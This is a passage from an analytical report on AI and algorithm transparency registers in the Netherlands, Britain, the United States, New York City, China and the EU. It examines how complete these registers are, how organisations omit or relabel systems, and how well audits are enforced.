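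The register kept growing without a law, by about 40 entries a month both before and after the ministry's letter. Political pressure can evidently produce entries. It may not produce the most important ones, because an organisation that omits a damaging system faces no fine. In the omission formula, *F* is then only the embarrassment of being found out.

The benefits agency Dienst Toeslagen shows how long an organisation can put up with that embarrassment. It pays the childcare benefit at the centre of the scandal that led to the register. Since 2022 it has used an algorithm to find parents who may have to repay a lot of this benefit and offer them personal help before they fall into debt. By June 2024 more than 1,800 parents had accepted help, most of whom the agency had found through the algorithm. In May 2025 the Netherlands Court of Audit reported serious flaws, including that staff who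 investigate abuse could read the notes of advisers in whom parents had confided. In December 2026 the newspaper *de Volkskrant* found that the agency was still using the algorithm and had not registered it, according to Dagblad010's *Dienst Toeslagen gebruikt nog bekritiseerd algoritme* (2026).

Public bodies may also withhold an algorithm, or the risk indicators it uses, if fraudsters could exploit the information, according to a November 2025 government letter to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house. They must be able to justify the exception. For example, someone who knows that a sudden change of address triggers an investigation can avoid changing it. But the exception applies mainly to systems that select people for investigation, where mistakes do the most harm. An entry could state how often such a system is wrong without revealing its risk indicators.

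The government's *Brief moties, toezeggingen en rapporten digitalisering* (2026) repeats a promise that national bodies will register their risk-selection algorithms by the end of 2026.

### One welfare check, field by field

Many entries in the national register now concern people with little money, which answers part of the criticism in *Dutch Comfort*. The Algorithm Register includes a series of checks that a foundation called the Inlichtingenbureau runs for municipalities. They look for welfare recipients who have savings, share a house, receive student finance, are in prison or are on the run from a prison sentence. The check on savings appears in the register's search results like this:

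| Field | What it contains | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Description | The foundation determines whether a person on welfare has assets above the limit, and alerts the municipality if so | Whether the check has flagged a particular person |
| Publication category | Impactful algorithms | How serious the effect is, and on how many people |
| Impact assessment | DPIA, an assessment of risks to personal data | Which risks it identified and what anyone did about them |
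| Status | In use | How often the check runs |
| Last change | 5 August 2025 | Whether the system changed or only the text |

The full description behind each result has more fields, including one for the reasons for and against using the algorithm. A woman whose municipality writes to ask her about a savings account can learn from even the short version that an automated check may have prompted the letter. She can then ask for the data and explain that the account belongs to her mother.

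However, people have to work out for themselves whether a register entry relates to their own case. For automated risk selection, the government has not yet decided whether decision letters must tell people that an algorithm selected them. It is waiting for a study of algorithmic decisions and administrative law. Telling affected people directly would probably help them more than a register entry they have to search for.

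To challenge the check itself, not just its result in her case, she would need to know how often it is wrong. Suppose it covers 50,000 people and sends 1,000 alerts, of which 200 are mistaken. The municipality could truthfully say that the check wrongly flags only 0.4 per cent of the people it covers, but a fifth of the people it flags would be under suspicion for no good reason. Calculating both figures requires the number of people checked, alerts and mistakes, and neither "in use" nor "DPIA" gives any of these.

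The entry also raises the question of who should register. The foundation runs the check, but the municipality receives the alert and decides what happens to the benefit. A resident who looks up her own municipality may find nothing if only the foundation registers. But if every municipality does, the same check appears hundreds of times, which makes the total number of entries an even worse measure of coverage.

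### Blank fields and bought-in software

The audit service also examined 37 entries from ten national organisations. Administrative fields, such as names and contact details, were nearly always correct, but the more important fields usually did not meet the register's own standard. Two thirds of the entries left the impact assessment field blank. In the considerations field, organisations listed advantages but almost never drawbacks. An outsider could not follow a third of the entries at all.

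A blank field could mean that nobody assessed the system, or that somebody did but forgot to record it. Either way, the organisations filled in what was easy to look up and left out what might invite questions. Lobbyists had done much the same when they described their work as "tax issues". The audit covered national bodies rather than municipalities, but both use the same form.

Five of the ten organisations had no procedure for registering algorithms they had bought, and two of them called this a blind spot. They were not always sure whether the developer or the user should make the entry. Gemeente.nu points out that this matters even more for municipalities, which often use suppliers' software. A municipality might register a small model built by its own analysts but omit the scoring tool in its benefits software.

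An auditor could measure the register's coverage of one such technology, face recognition, by checking what share of the municipalities that use it have registered it. More than half of Dutch municipalities use automatic face comparison to verify people's identity, according to Gemeente.nu's *Meer dan helft gemeenten gebruikt gezichtsscans bij vaststellen identiteit* (2026). There are roughly 340 municipalities, so at least 170 would have something to register. The government has no overview of which municipalities follow the privacy rules when they use face comparison.

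### What ten cities could produce on request

Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights group, tested the cities' records without relying on the register. It sent freedom-of-information requests to the ten largest municipalities for existing documents about how they used algorithms. Its report, *Lots of room for improvement surrounding the algorithm use in municipalities*, states that only Nijmegen answered within the four weeks the law allowed. Amsterdam, Utrecht and Groningen also supplied documents, but late.

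Bits of Freedom concluded that the cities' inventories were in poor condition and that the cities had little experience of accounting for algorithms in public. The documents it did receive could not always justify the use of an algorithm. Cities often applied the most complex and intrusive systems to welfare recipients, teenagers and residents of "problem neighbourhoods". They tended to describe these systems as a way to offer support as well as enforce the rules, but the group found that little support followed.

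Slow answers are weak evidence about the register, because cities answer many information requests late. The study also gives no coverage rate. But a city that cannot list its algorithms for a campaign group within the legal deadline is unlikely to have a complete list to publish. The ten largest cities also have the most staff for this kind of work. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, the Dutch data protection authority, says smaller organisations fall behind on transparency more often because they have less capacity to manage new technology.

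Amsterdam, one of the first two cities to set up a public register, was among the four that produced documents. Having to write register entries may have helped. But Nijmegen, Utrecht and Groningen also produced documents, and Utrecht and Groningen had other arrangements that could explain their results. Utrecht has its own impact assessment, which tests algorithms against ethical frameworks as well as the law, and Groningen has an ethics committee that advises on new technology. Bits of Freedom wants impact assessments for all municipal algorithms and a legal duty to register the high-impact ones.

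### Whether writing entries changed the systems

Officials who worked on the registers believe the registers did some good inside the organisation. Lisette Kalshoven, who leads Amsterdam's digital rights team, says that being open about an algorithm pushes an organisation "to stay critical" and to keep checking that the algorithm complies with the law. Schmidt said that making the register had helped persuade colleagues to document algorithms uniformly. It is plausible that managers learn from having to describe their work, but both officials have a stake in the project, and neither named a system that the city had changed because of its entry in the register.

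Any improvement in Amsterdam's algorithms could also have come from other measures the city introduced at about the same time. In 2020 it adopted a set of checks for privacy, bias and legality. The first step in its quality procedure for new software is to decide whether the city should want the system at all, and an ethics leaflet, modelled on those packed with medicines, accompanies a project from one department to the next. The city also began to insist in its contracts that it owns all the data a project generates, which shocked suppliers. Schmidt described that change as part of the city's wider work on data ethics and did not attribute it to the register.

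Interviews are unlikely to separate the register's effects from other causes of change. Lavín Barrientos (2024), in *Algorithmic Governance in Local Governments*, interviewed current and former Amsterdam officials, the register's software supplier and outside experts. The thesis examines what helped and hindered the city in introducing the register, which is useful to another city that wants one, but it was not designed to find out how the algorithms would have developed without the register. No study described here compares municipalities before and after they joined the national register, or counts how many residents read entries, use them in an appeal or send comments.

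Specialists use this kind of documentation. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026), a study built around algorithm registers, includes an interview question about why a municipality had deployed a system called Avola without "proper tools provided for evaluation, auditing, and assurance of the algorithm". Few residents could ask such a precise question. Journalists have used the register too, but the report on Dienst Toeslagen was about a missing entry. Politicians have mostly asked for more entries and said less about existing ones.

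Amsterdam abandoned one of its most sensitive systems, a model called Smart Check that scored welfare applications and flagged some for investigation. In 2025, Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper *Trouw* jointly reconstructed what happened. An early version wrongly flagged applicants without Dutch nationality more often than others. The city adjusted the training data to correct this and tried the model on real applications in 2023. In that trial, the model wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often, and it was no better than caseworkers at choosing whom to investigate, so the city dropped it.

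The city stopped because it had measured the model's mistakes by nationality and sex in a trial, and because its politicians accepted the result. The register plays no part in that explanation. An advisory council that included welfare recipients had also objected to the model. It could object before the trial began because officials had consulted it about their plans, whereas residents who find a system in the register usually find one already in use.

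## National inventories of government AI in Britain and the United States

Britain and the United States both require public bodies to disclose their use of AI, whereas the Dutch government has decided for now against a legal duty to register algorithms. British departments must publish a detailed record of each tool that affects the public. American federal agencies must list their uses of AI every year, and must add safeguards to the riskiest ones or stop using them. The British register has grown slowly, and nobody knows how complete it is. The American inventory is much longer, but an agency can avoid the safeguards by deciding that a system is not among the riskiest.

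### What British departments have to publish

The Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard began in November 2021 as a voluntary template for public bodies to explain how and why they use an algorithmic tool. On 6 February 2024 the UK government made it mandatory for central government, through policy rather than law.

The *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024), which came out ten months later, covers all departments, and other central bodies that deal with the public, such as the prison service. From the pilot stage onwards, they must publish a record for any tool that interacts directly with the public or has a "significant influence" on decisions about people. A tool that only scores applications to decide which ones staff open first can count, even if a human makes every decision.

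The same software can be in scope for one use and out of scope for another. A program that turns handwriting into text is out of scope if an archive uses it on old documents. It may be in scope if a department uses it on application forms, because it could misread some people's handwriting more often and reduce their chances of success. Civil servants' use of Microsoft Copilot to summarise a meeting doesn't require a record, and neither does a model that estimates total demand for a service.

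The exemptions follow freedom-of-information law. Officials imagine that somebody has requested the full record, and publish what they would release in reply. Usually they replace a sensitive detail with a general description. They may withhold the whole record only if they would refuse to confirm that the tool exists. An advantage of this test is that outsiders who suspect an omission can repeat it by sending a real request and comparing the answer with the register.

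### Ten slow months, then a jump

The mandate had little immediate effect. In March 2024, the National Audit Office, which audits the government, found only seven records, and 8 of the 32 bodies that answered its survey said they always or usually complied, as Computer Weekly reported. On 17 December 2024, the government published 14 records, listed in the press release *New records detail how AI helps government make quick, accurate decisions*. The Public Accounts Committee, a committee of MPs, counted 33 in January 2025 (*Use of AI in Government*, 2025). At most 12 more can therefore have appeared between the auditors' count and the December release.

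The counts for May 2025 come from two pages by the Government Digital Service, the central team that runs the register: *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025) and *Working in the open*. The count for April 2026 comes from *Designing transparency for government AI*, an article on the OECD's AI website. The last count is an unofficial one by Tesseract Academy, which collected every published record.

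| Date | Records | What had happened since the previous count |
|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | 7 | The standard had become mandatory in February |
| January 2025 | 33 | Scope policy and 14 new records in December |
| 8 May 2025 | 59 | Link to spending approval in February, MPs' report in March |
| Later in May 2025 | Over 70 | Simpler template |
| April 2026 | 125 | Support sessions from July, deadline for departments at the end of 2025 |
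| About August 2026 | 136 | No new deadline announced on the central team's progress page |

The link to spending approval cannot explain the jump that winter, because almost 30 records appeared in the two months before the link was introduced, according to PublicTechnology. The scope policy is a likelier cause, since departments had no settled definition of which tools counted until December. The central team was in any case introducing the duty in phases. But the low take-up was also attracting criticism, and MPs were taking evidence on it, so departments that expected questions from a committee had good reason to complete their records. The dates alone don't show whether this pressure or the clearer rules led departments to publish.

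Public bodies published about nine records a month from January to May 2025. The spending rule may have contributed, but ten of those records came from devolved administrations and local government, which the mandate does not cover. Over the next eleven months the pace fell to about five a month, although the central team was offering public bodies tailored help to map their tools and write records. Departments had probably dealt with the easy cases first, and some may have had few tools left to report, so the slowdown doesn't necessarily mean that the help failed.

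### Money in exchange for a promise

Spending approval is the closest thing the British register has to a compliance checkpoint. In a written answer of 24 February 2026, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Government Departments* (2026), the minister Ian Murray said that a team requesting money for a tool within the register's scope must commit to publishing a record before it receives the funds.

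The official guidance, *Publish a record of algorithmic tools using the ATRS* (2025), is weaker than that. A team may either publish a record or show how it plans to. The team has to explain itself only if officials rated the request high on a scale of risk and importance, or gave it a "control" assurance rating. If the team answers "no", the request does not automatically fail, but the team must explain why it can't comply.

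Teams can therefore get the money by making a promise, and the guidance sets no penalty for breaking it. In Brussels, by contrast, an official can check that a lobbyist has registered before agreeing to a meeting. The British rule also affects only new spending, and a fraud model that a department's own analysts built in 2019 may run for years without a new budget. The rating also depends partly on cost. According to PublicTechnology, a digital service counts as high risk at £50 million over its lifetime, but a cheap scoring model can easily do more harm than an expensive website. In the omission formula, the value *G* that an organisation loses by staying out of the register is close to zero for such a model.

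### Complete according to the departments' own lists

In December 2025 the Government Digital Service announced that departments had met a target to publish records for all the tools within scope that they had identified by March of that year. It overstated the result by calling it "a full picture" of how central government services use data and algorithms. Each department had drawn up its own list of tools, and the target left out any tools identified in the following nine months. The target also did not apply to agencies outside the departments, although these agencies deliver many services.

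The government has no independent list to check the transparency records against. Murray also conceded in February that there is "no single mandated reporting mechanism that centrally tallies every operational tool". Eleven days earlier, when another MP asked whether his department kept a register of AI systems across government, Murray had pointed to the transparency records. In November 2025 he told parliament that public bodies had published "over 36" records, according to Parallel Parliament's *Public Sector* (2025), although the central team had counted more than 70 half a year earlier.

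The 136 records come from 73 public bodies. That is less than two each, but like the Dutch average it proves little about coverage.

The register does include consequential systems. The official repository, *Find out how algorithmic tools are used in public organisations*, lists tools that assess the risk that offenders under supervision will reoffend, and one that looks for fraud risk among people who request an advance of Universal Credit, the main benefit for people of working age. It also lists a mortgage repayment calculator and many chatbots. A register without fines can evidently include sensitive systems, but the ones departments chose to list don't show whether they left others out.

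### An evaluation of trust, and a letter about something else

The Government Digital Service reports that in March 2026 it evaluated how well the records increase public understanding of government algorithms and trust in them. Its progress page gives no findings. The *Roadmap quarterly report* (2026), which also covers March, does not mention the evaluation.

According to the progress page, officials carried it out by analysing published records. They could judge from this whether the records are clear and complete, but to measure trust they would have to ask people, preferably after showing a record to a randomly chosen half of them. Trust is also a strange measure of success, because an honest record of a tool that wrongly accused one claimant in five should make readers trust the tool less.

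In a March 2025 report, the Public Accounts Committee asked for an update within six months on whether departments were complying with the standard. Emran Mian, the senior official at the responsible department, wrote to the committee about that report in July 2026, but he responded to a separate recommendation on the shortage of digital skills and did not mention the records. None of these official accounts names a tool that a department changed or abandoned because it had to write a record.

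### The American inventory and its high-impact category

Federal agencies in the United States must keep an inventory of their AI uses under Executive Order 13960, which President Trump signed in December 2020. Congress put the duty into law two years later, in the Advancing American AI Act. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the White House, sets the detailed rules, most recently in an April 2025 memorandum.

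US agencies reported more than 3,000 uses of AI for 2025, according to a news report cited in Froude's *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance* (2026). The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which runs border control, immigration enforcement and airport security, listed 67 uses in 2023. It listed 198 for 2024, according to New America's *DHS Must Continue Publishing Its AI Inventory*, and 158 of those were active, according to Just Security's *A Start for AI Transparency at DHS with Room to Grow*. The 2025 inventory lists 238, including 86 in law enforcement (Briefly's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI*). The totals rose both because the department adopted more AI and because it got better at listing it.

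The inventories also leave out secret systems. *The Department of Homeland Security Simplified Artificial Intelligence Use Case Inventory* (2025) covers only "unclassified and non-sensitive" uses, and agencies have to publish their inventories only "to the extent practicable".

Unlike the British standard, the American rules impose duties on agencies for the entries classed as high-impact. A use is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights or safety. The agency must test the system before use, assess its impact, monitor it for harm, train staff, build in fail-safes, and give people a way to appeal and to comment. OMB told agencies to "safely discontinue" any high-impact use that did not meet these requirements by 3 April 2026.

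OMB presumes that certain uses of AI, such as those involving law enforcement or biometric data, are high-impact, but the agency using the AI can determine that a particular use is not. Pilots are exempt if they are limited in scale and duration.

### What auditors found at Homeland Security

The Department of Homeland Security's AI inventory has had problems for years. In November 2023 the department added facial comparison systems that it should have listed earlier, and a lawyer quoted in EPIC's *Homeland Security adds facial comparison, machine learning uses to AI inventory* (2023) called the late and incomplete disclosure "concerning". In February 2024 GAO reported that the department had not verified whether the entries were AI. GAO examined the two cybersecurity entries and found that one wasn't AI and should not have been listed.

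In February 2026, GAO found that DHS's latest AI inventory contained the required information, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026). That October, *DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* (Levinson-Waldman and Stafford, 2026) concluded that DHS and its immigration enforcement agency, ICE, had failed to meet even the minimal transparency standards set by the Trump administration.

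The two verdicts conflict less than they appear to. An auditor can confirm that a spreadsheet has the required columns even if the entries contain little information about how well a system works. EconoTimes notes that the records give little detail on how well immigration enforcement tools perform. GAO also reported two months before the April deadline, when agencies could still describe their safeguards as in progress.

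### Two versions of the same spreadsheet

The Department of Homeland Security posted an updated inventory in July 2026, three months after the deadline. The update filled in most of the missing information on safeguards for its more than 50 high-impact uses. FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) compared the new version with the one from January and found that the department had also changed or removed other entries.

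| System | Change between January and July | Reason the department gave |
|---|---|---|
| Mobile identity tool for travellers | No longer high-impact; information on safeguards deleted | None |
| Visa database with facial recognition | No longer high-impact | Works as an advanced search and is not a principal basis for decisions |
| ICE licence plate reader | From operational to pilot; information on safeguards deleted | None |
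| Airport security screening tool | Now high-impact; information on safeguards added | None |
| Assistant for airport security's customer service staff | Entry deleted | None |

Anyone who looked only at the July version would have missed most of this. The British policy handles withdrawn tools better because it tells departments to mark the record "Retired" and leave it on the website.

Entries can also appear months after agencies start using a tool. ICE began using a translation tool in immigration interviews in June 2025, but the inventory did not show it as deployed until July 2026. Border and immigration agents began using Mobile Fortify, a face recognition app, in May 2025, and the department listed it the following January, according to FedScoop.

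### Did the deadline stop anything?

Homeland Security retired four systems between January and July, three of them high-impact. ICE stopped using its "Hurricane Score", which since February 2019 had rated people awaiting immigration decisions from one to five on their risk of absconding. It also dropped a tool for screening job applicants' CVs that it had introduced only in January 2026. The Coast Guard retired a camera system for spotting people in distress in the water.

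This is some of the best evidence that an AI inventory may have changed what an organisation does. The timing fits OMB's order that agencies discontinue high-impact systems lacking the required safeguards. But FedScoop reports no explanation from the department, and other explanations are possible. Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution guessed that the Hurricane Score had not been much help. ICE was also under scrutiny over its rapid hiring, which could account for the decision on the CV tool. If the deadline was the cause, the order to stop using non-compliant systems should get most of the credit, because public disclosure alone had set no deadline for change.

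It is harder to say whether the remaining systems became safer. The department may have tested them before April but recorded the tests late, tested them between April and July, or mainly improved the paperwork. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American campaign group, asked what had happened during those three months to systems with no recorded safeguards. Under OMB's rule, agencies should have switched off any that did not comply. The inventory records when a system went into operation, but doesn't show whether an agency suspended it for a few weeks in spring.

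### Relabelling a system as lower risk

An agency that reclassifies a system as not high-impact escapes a set of duties. It can do this without changing the system, by changing only its judgement of how much the output matters. In this respect it is more like lobbyists who estimate their own share of time spent lobbying than a chemical plant, which must use at least slightly less solvent to fall below its reporting threshold.

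Relabelling a system is in one respect less harmful to transparency than ceasing to report a chemical, because the system stays in the inventory as "presumed high-impact but determined not", where journalists can find it and ask about it. But Homeland Security used this label heavily in January, as FedScoop noted, and the July update gave no reason for at least one of the new downgrades. Tom Bowman, also of the Center for Democracy & Technology, said that such decisions need the most explanation but come with the least.

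The usual justification is that a human reviews the output. Froude, a researcher at the advocacy group Democracy Forward, calls this a fallacy because AI output influences the people who review it. Her objection is strong, but the degree of influence will differ from system to system, and an agency could measure it. Suppose officers review 1,000 face matches and reject 20. The low rejection rate may mean that the software is very accurate or that the officers accept whatever it suggests. The agency could mix 50 matches it knows to be wrong into the officers' ordinary work. If they accepted 40 of them, the software would in practice be a principal basis for the decision, even if the procedure requires human review.

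The British definition largely avoids this argument, because a tool that "meaningfully assists" a decision is within scope even when a person makes the decision. British departments also have much less to gain from a narrow reading. It would only spare them writing a record, whereas an American agency that avoids the high-impact label avoids testing, monitoring and appeals, and the risk of having to switch the system off.

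Moving a system back to the pilot stage can have the same effect. The licence plate reader had been operational since September 2025 when ICE relabelled it a pilot. OMB still expects pilots to apply the safeguards "where practicable", but ICE deleted the fields on safeguards, which had all read "in-progress", so the public can no longer see whether this pilot applies them.

FedScoop reports no penalty for the missed deadline or the unexplained changes. According to *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (Wilkinson, 2026), a new AI directive that Homeland Security issued in October 2026 lets the department's chief AI officer waive any of the directive's requirements, even its bans on particular uses. The department could therefore use a waiver to exempt a system from those requirements without reclassifying it.

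## Disclosure duties on companies that use AI: New York City, China and the EU

Governments can order their own departments to list their AI systems, but New York City, China and the European Union have also placed disclosure duties on private companies. In New York, employers judge for themselves whether the law covers their hiring software, and most have published nothing. In China, a company needs the regulator's approval before it can offer a chatbot to the public, so filing is more like applying for a licence. In the EU, a provider will be able to exempt its own system from the rules for high-risk AI, but will have to enter it in a public database.

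### New York's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect on 5 July 2023, covers employers and employment agencies that use an "automated employment decision tool" to screen people for jobs or promotions in the city. *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a note by the law firm DLA Piper, describes three duties. Every year, the employer must have an independent auditor test the tool for bias by sex, race and ethnicity. The employer must also post a summary of the latest audit on a website, and tell candidates that it will use the tool and which qualifications and characteristics the tool assesses.

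New York City doesn't collect the audits in one place, so strictly speaking this is a duty to disclose without a register, and anyone who wants an overview has to search websites one by one. Fleischer-Black's *NYC AI Audit Law* reported in September 2023 finding results from only five companies, although a team of academics had found audits from 14 employers by early August.

The main figure in an audit is the impact ratio:

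impact ratio = a group's selection rate ÷ the selection rate of the most selected group

Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and the software passes 50 of the men and 42 of the women to the next round. The selection rates are 0.50 and 0.42, so the women's impact ratio is 0.42 ÷ 0.50 = 0.84. If the software scores applicants instead of selecting them, the auditor compares the share of each group that scored above the median.

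Under the four-fifths rule of thumb, federal agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, although a rejected applicant's lawyer might quote the figure in court.

### Why a good ratio may mean little

In *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues analysed the 116 audits they could find from the law's first 16 months. In 83 per cent of them, the auditor did not know the race or sex of some applicants. These gaps can change the ratios a lot. Suppose that in the example above, another 20 applicants did not state their sex. If all 20 were women and the software rejected them, the women's true selection rate would be 42 ÷ 120 = 0.35 and their ratio 0.70. If it passed them all, their ratio would be 1.03. Gerchick and colleagues did this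 calculation for the audits that disclosed how many people were missing, and found that 70 per cent of the ratios would be below 0.8 in the worst case. The share fell to 28 per cent when they assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as the others.

Auditors may also pool data from several employers that use the same tool. If the tool passes 60 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women at one company, and the reverse at another, the ratio is 0.67 for women at the first company and for men at the second. In the pooled data, the tool passes 100 of 200 men and 100 of 200 women, so both companies can post a ratio of 1. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) points out that the city's worked example appears to merge data across jobs and employers in this way.

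A few auditors had no real applicants to study and made up test data, in some cases by generating scores at random, so their audits cannot show how the tool treats people.

### 18 audits from 391 employers

*Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known study of compliance. In the autumn of 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites and job adverts of 391 employers as if they were looking for work, spending up to half an hour on each employer. Counting a few additions from the employers themselves, 18 had posted an audit and 13 a notice to candidates. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City, 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice.

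The other 373 employers had not necessarily broken the law. An employer whose audit could not be found might not use such a tool, might have decided that its tool doesn't count, or might still be looking for an auditor. It might also have posted the audit where nobody could find it, or paid for one and not published the results. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". Researchers can count the employers that visibly comply, but not those that violate the law, because they don't know how many employers it covers. The sample also leaned towards employers that hire Cornell graduates, so it is weak evidence about warehouses or restaurants.

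Employers appear to hold back bad results. Almost all of the 386 impact ratios in the published audits were above 0.8. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many, if not most, tools on the market fall below that level. Several had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer took down an audit that had shown two ratios below 0.8, although it may have stopped using the tool.

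But in the larger collection, which Gerchick and colleagues analysed, 53 per cent of the audits contained at least one ratio below 0.8. The two findings are compatible because the reports in the first study contained about 30 ratios each. If every second report had a single ratio below 0.8, nearly all the ratios would still be above that level.

The penalties give employers little reason to publish a bad result. Fines run from 500 to 1,500 dollars per violation per day, and Wright and colleagues put the maximum at 547,500 dollars a year, while a discrimination case can cost much more. In the omission formula, *C* may then exceed *F*, in which case better detection alone would not be enough to make employers publish. However, the law doesn't specify whether a violation means one tool, one job advert or one applicant. If the city counted each applicant as a violation, the fines for a large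 employer could be many times higher.

### How an employer can decide that it is exempt

The law covers a tool only if it "substantially assists or replaces" human discretion. Under the city's rules, this means the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached in another way.

Suppose an employer ranks applicants by a weighted total, with 40 per cent for the software's score, 30 per cent for a recruiter's reading of the CV and 30 per cent for a written test. The software's score has the most weight, so the law applies. If the employer changes the weights to 33, 34 and 33 per cent, the law no longer applies and the same software doesn't need an audit, although the ranking may hardly change. Outsiders can't see the weights, and many employers probably don't use explicit ones, so whether the law applies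 to them depends on how a manager describes the process.

Of the 26 employers that replied to the research team's questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them, and some of them were surely right. One of the published audits began with a long disclaimer in which the employer argued that its tool was not covered either.

Another of the 26 said that it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York City to comply. That is a change in conduct, and Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) suggests that other employers were cautious too. But applicants in other cities still faced the same software, much as power companies moved their emissions to plants outside the register. It is also unclear whether the New York applicants were better off, because the law doesn't require employers to measure how biased their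 recruiters are.

### Checking the city's enforcement

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies in the state, published an audit of how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had enforced the law up to June 2025. The Comptroller called the department's enforcement ineffective. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the state's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. The department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

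The department relied on complaints, but few reached it. When auditors rang the city's helpline about hiring tools, 75 per cent of their calls went to the wrong place. A technology vendor's blog post, *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, reports two complaints in two years. Better telephone routing would have a limited effect, because applicants who don't know that software rejected them have nothing to complain about. According to a newsletter from the Comptroller, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the department had particular trouble identifying violations when employers disclosed nothing. A disclosure law that depends on complaints will therefore mostly catch employers that have already disclosed something.

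The department agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including interviews with employers and demonstrations of their tools where appropriate. In November 2026, WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) advised companies to expect more aggressive enforcement from the department, which has a new commissioner and more money and staff. That forecast covers the department's work in general, so hiring software may or may not be a priority. DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)* page lists the rule that took effect in July 2023, with the definition that lets employers exempt themselves. The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) orders a study of how such tools affect employees, but does not itself stop employers from using that exemption.

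### China's filings

China has two overlapping filing duties. According to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in China*, rules in force since 1 March 2022 apply to companies that use recommendation algorithms in online services. A company must file its algorithm if the service can influence public opinion or mobilise people, as a news feed or video app can. Companies that offer generative AI to the public must file the service as well. *Cybersecurity 2026* (Yin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) explains that a chatbot therefore needs both filings, while a product without generative AI needs only the first.

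The regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, receives much more information than the public sees. The Carnegie Endowment (2022), an American think tank, studied the user manual for the algorithm registry. Companies have to list their data sets and assess the security of their own algorithms, but neither appears in the public version, which gives basic facts such as the algorithm's name, owner and purpose. The think tank found no sign that companies were also handing over their code, although some observers had assumed they were.

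A developer of generative AI has to show how its product avoids 31 categories of risk, according to Briefly's *Thousands of Companies Are Driving China's AI Boom*. The categories range from age and gender discrimination to "violating core socialist values". The company applies to the regulator's local office, which forwards the application to the national office for final approval. The tool appears in the public list only after that approval.

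The list is growing quickly. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) reports that 748 generative AI services had completed the national filing by the end of 2025, 446 of them that year. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China announced registered generative AI service information* records a total of 796 by 28 February 2026. Another 481 applications had gone through a simpler local registration for products that run on somebody else's filed model. A travel company that uses a filed model for its booking assistant, for example, needs only to register locally.

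### A licence with a public list attached

The 2022 rules formally require only a notification, since a company may file its algorithm up to ten working days after the service starts. But generative AI also needs approval, so in practice its filing works as a licence. A live product must display its filing or registration number prominently, so an inspector or a rival can spot an unfiled chatbot by opening it. AppInChina's *What is China’s AI Algorithm Filing?*, a page by a company that sells help with filings, mentions fines and business restrictions for companies that operate without a filing. In the omission formula, both *p* and *G* are high, because omission is easy to detect and a company that does not file may lose access to the Chinese market.

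Developers in China very likely change their models to pass the regulator's review. Under a technical standard from 2024, a model should refuse at least 95 per cent of a set of test questions that it ought not to answer, and a model without special training would probably fail. That year, an employee of an AI company in Hangzhou told the *Financial Times* that its model had failed the first review and passed the second after some guesswork and adjustment, but this is one anonymous account. The regulator lists only the services it approved, so outsiders can't count how many changed before launch, or tell whether the changes reduced discrimination or only removed political content.

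Publicity seems to contribute little to the effect of China's system. Without the public list, the regulator would still have the self-assessments and could still refuse approval, whereas almost nothing would remain of New York City's system if employers took down their audits. The Chinese case is therefore good evidence that companies respond when they need permission, but weak evidence about the effect of disclosure alone. The generative AI rules also apply to services offered to the public, so a Chinese employer that uses AI internally to rank job applicants doesn't have to file it under them.

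### Who will appear in the EU database

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets requirements for "high-risk" AI. Annex III lists sensitive uses such as hiring, credit scoring, education, welfare benefits and policing. Article 49 sets out who must register systems for these uses, and Article 71 requires the European Commission to run the database. The full text is in the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up version, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

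The provider has to register itself and its system before putting the system on the market. Deployers have to register their use only if they are public authorities or act on behalf of one. Suppose a software company sells a tool for ranking job applicants to 300 private firms and one city council. The database will contain an entry for the tool and one for the council's use, but nothing on the 300 firms unless they register voluntarily. A rejected applicant can look up what the tool is for, but not whether the firm that rejected her used it. The Act partly makes up for this by requiring deployers to tell people when a listed high-risk system helps make decisions about them.

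This division of work is cheap, because the company that built the system describes it once. But the entry won't show how each employer uses the scores, and the form doesn't ask for the number of people affected or the error rate in practice. (The Act handles serious incidents under a separate reporting duty.)

Entries for systems used in policing, migration, asylum and border control go into a secure section that only the Commission and certain national authorities can read. These entries are also shorter, and public authorities don't have to summarise their impact assessments. Some secrecy is reasonable, as it is for the Dutch fraud checks, but this rule hides the whole entry from the public, including the fact that a police force uses the system. The exemption for Britain's transparency records is narrower.

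### Exempt, by the provider's own account

Under Article 6(3), a system for one of the listed uses is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk to people's health, safety or rights. It must also meet at least one of four conditions:

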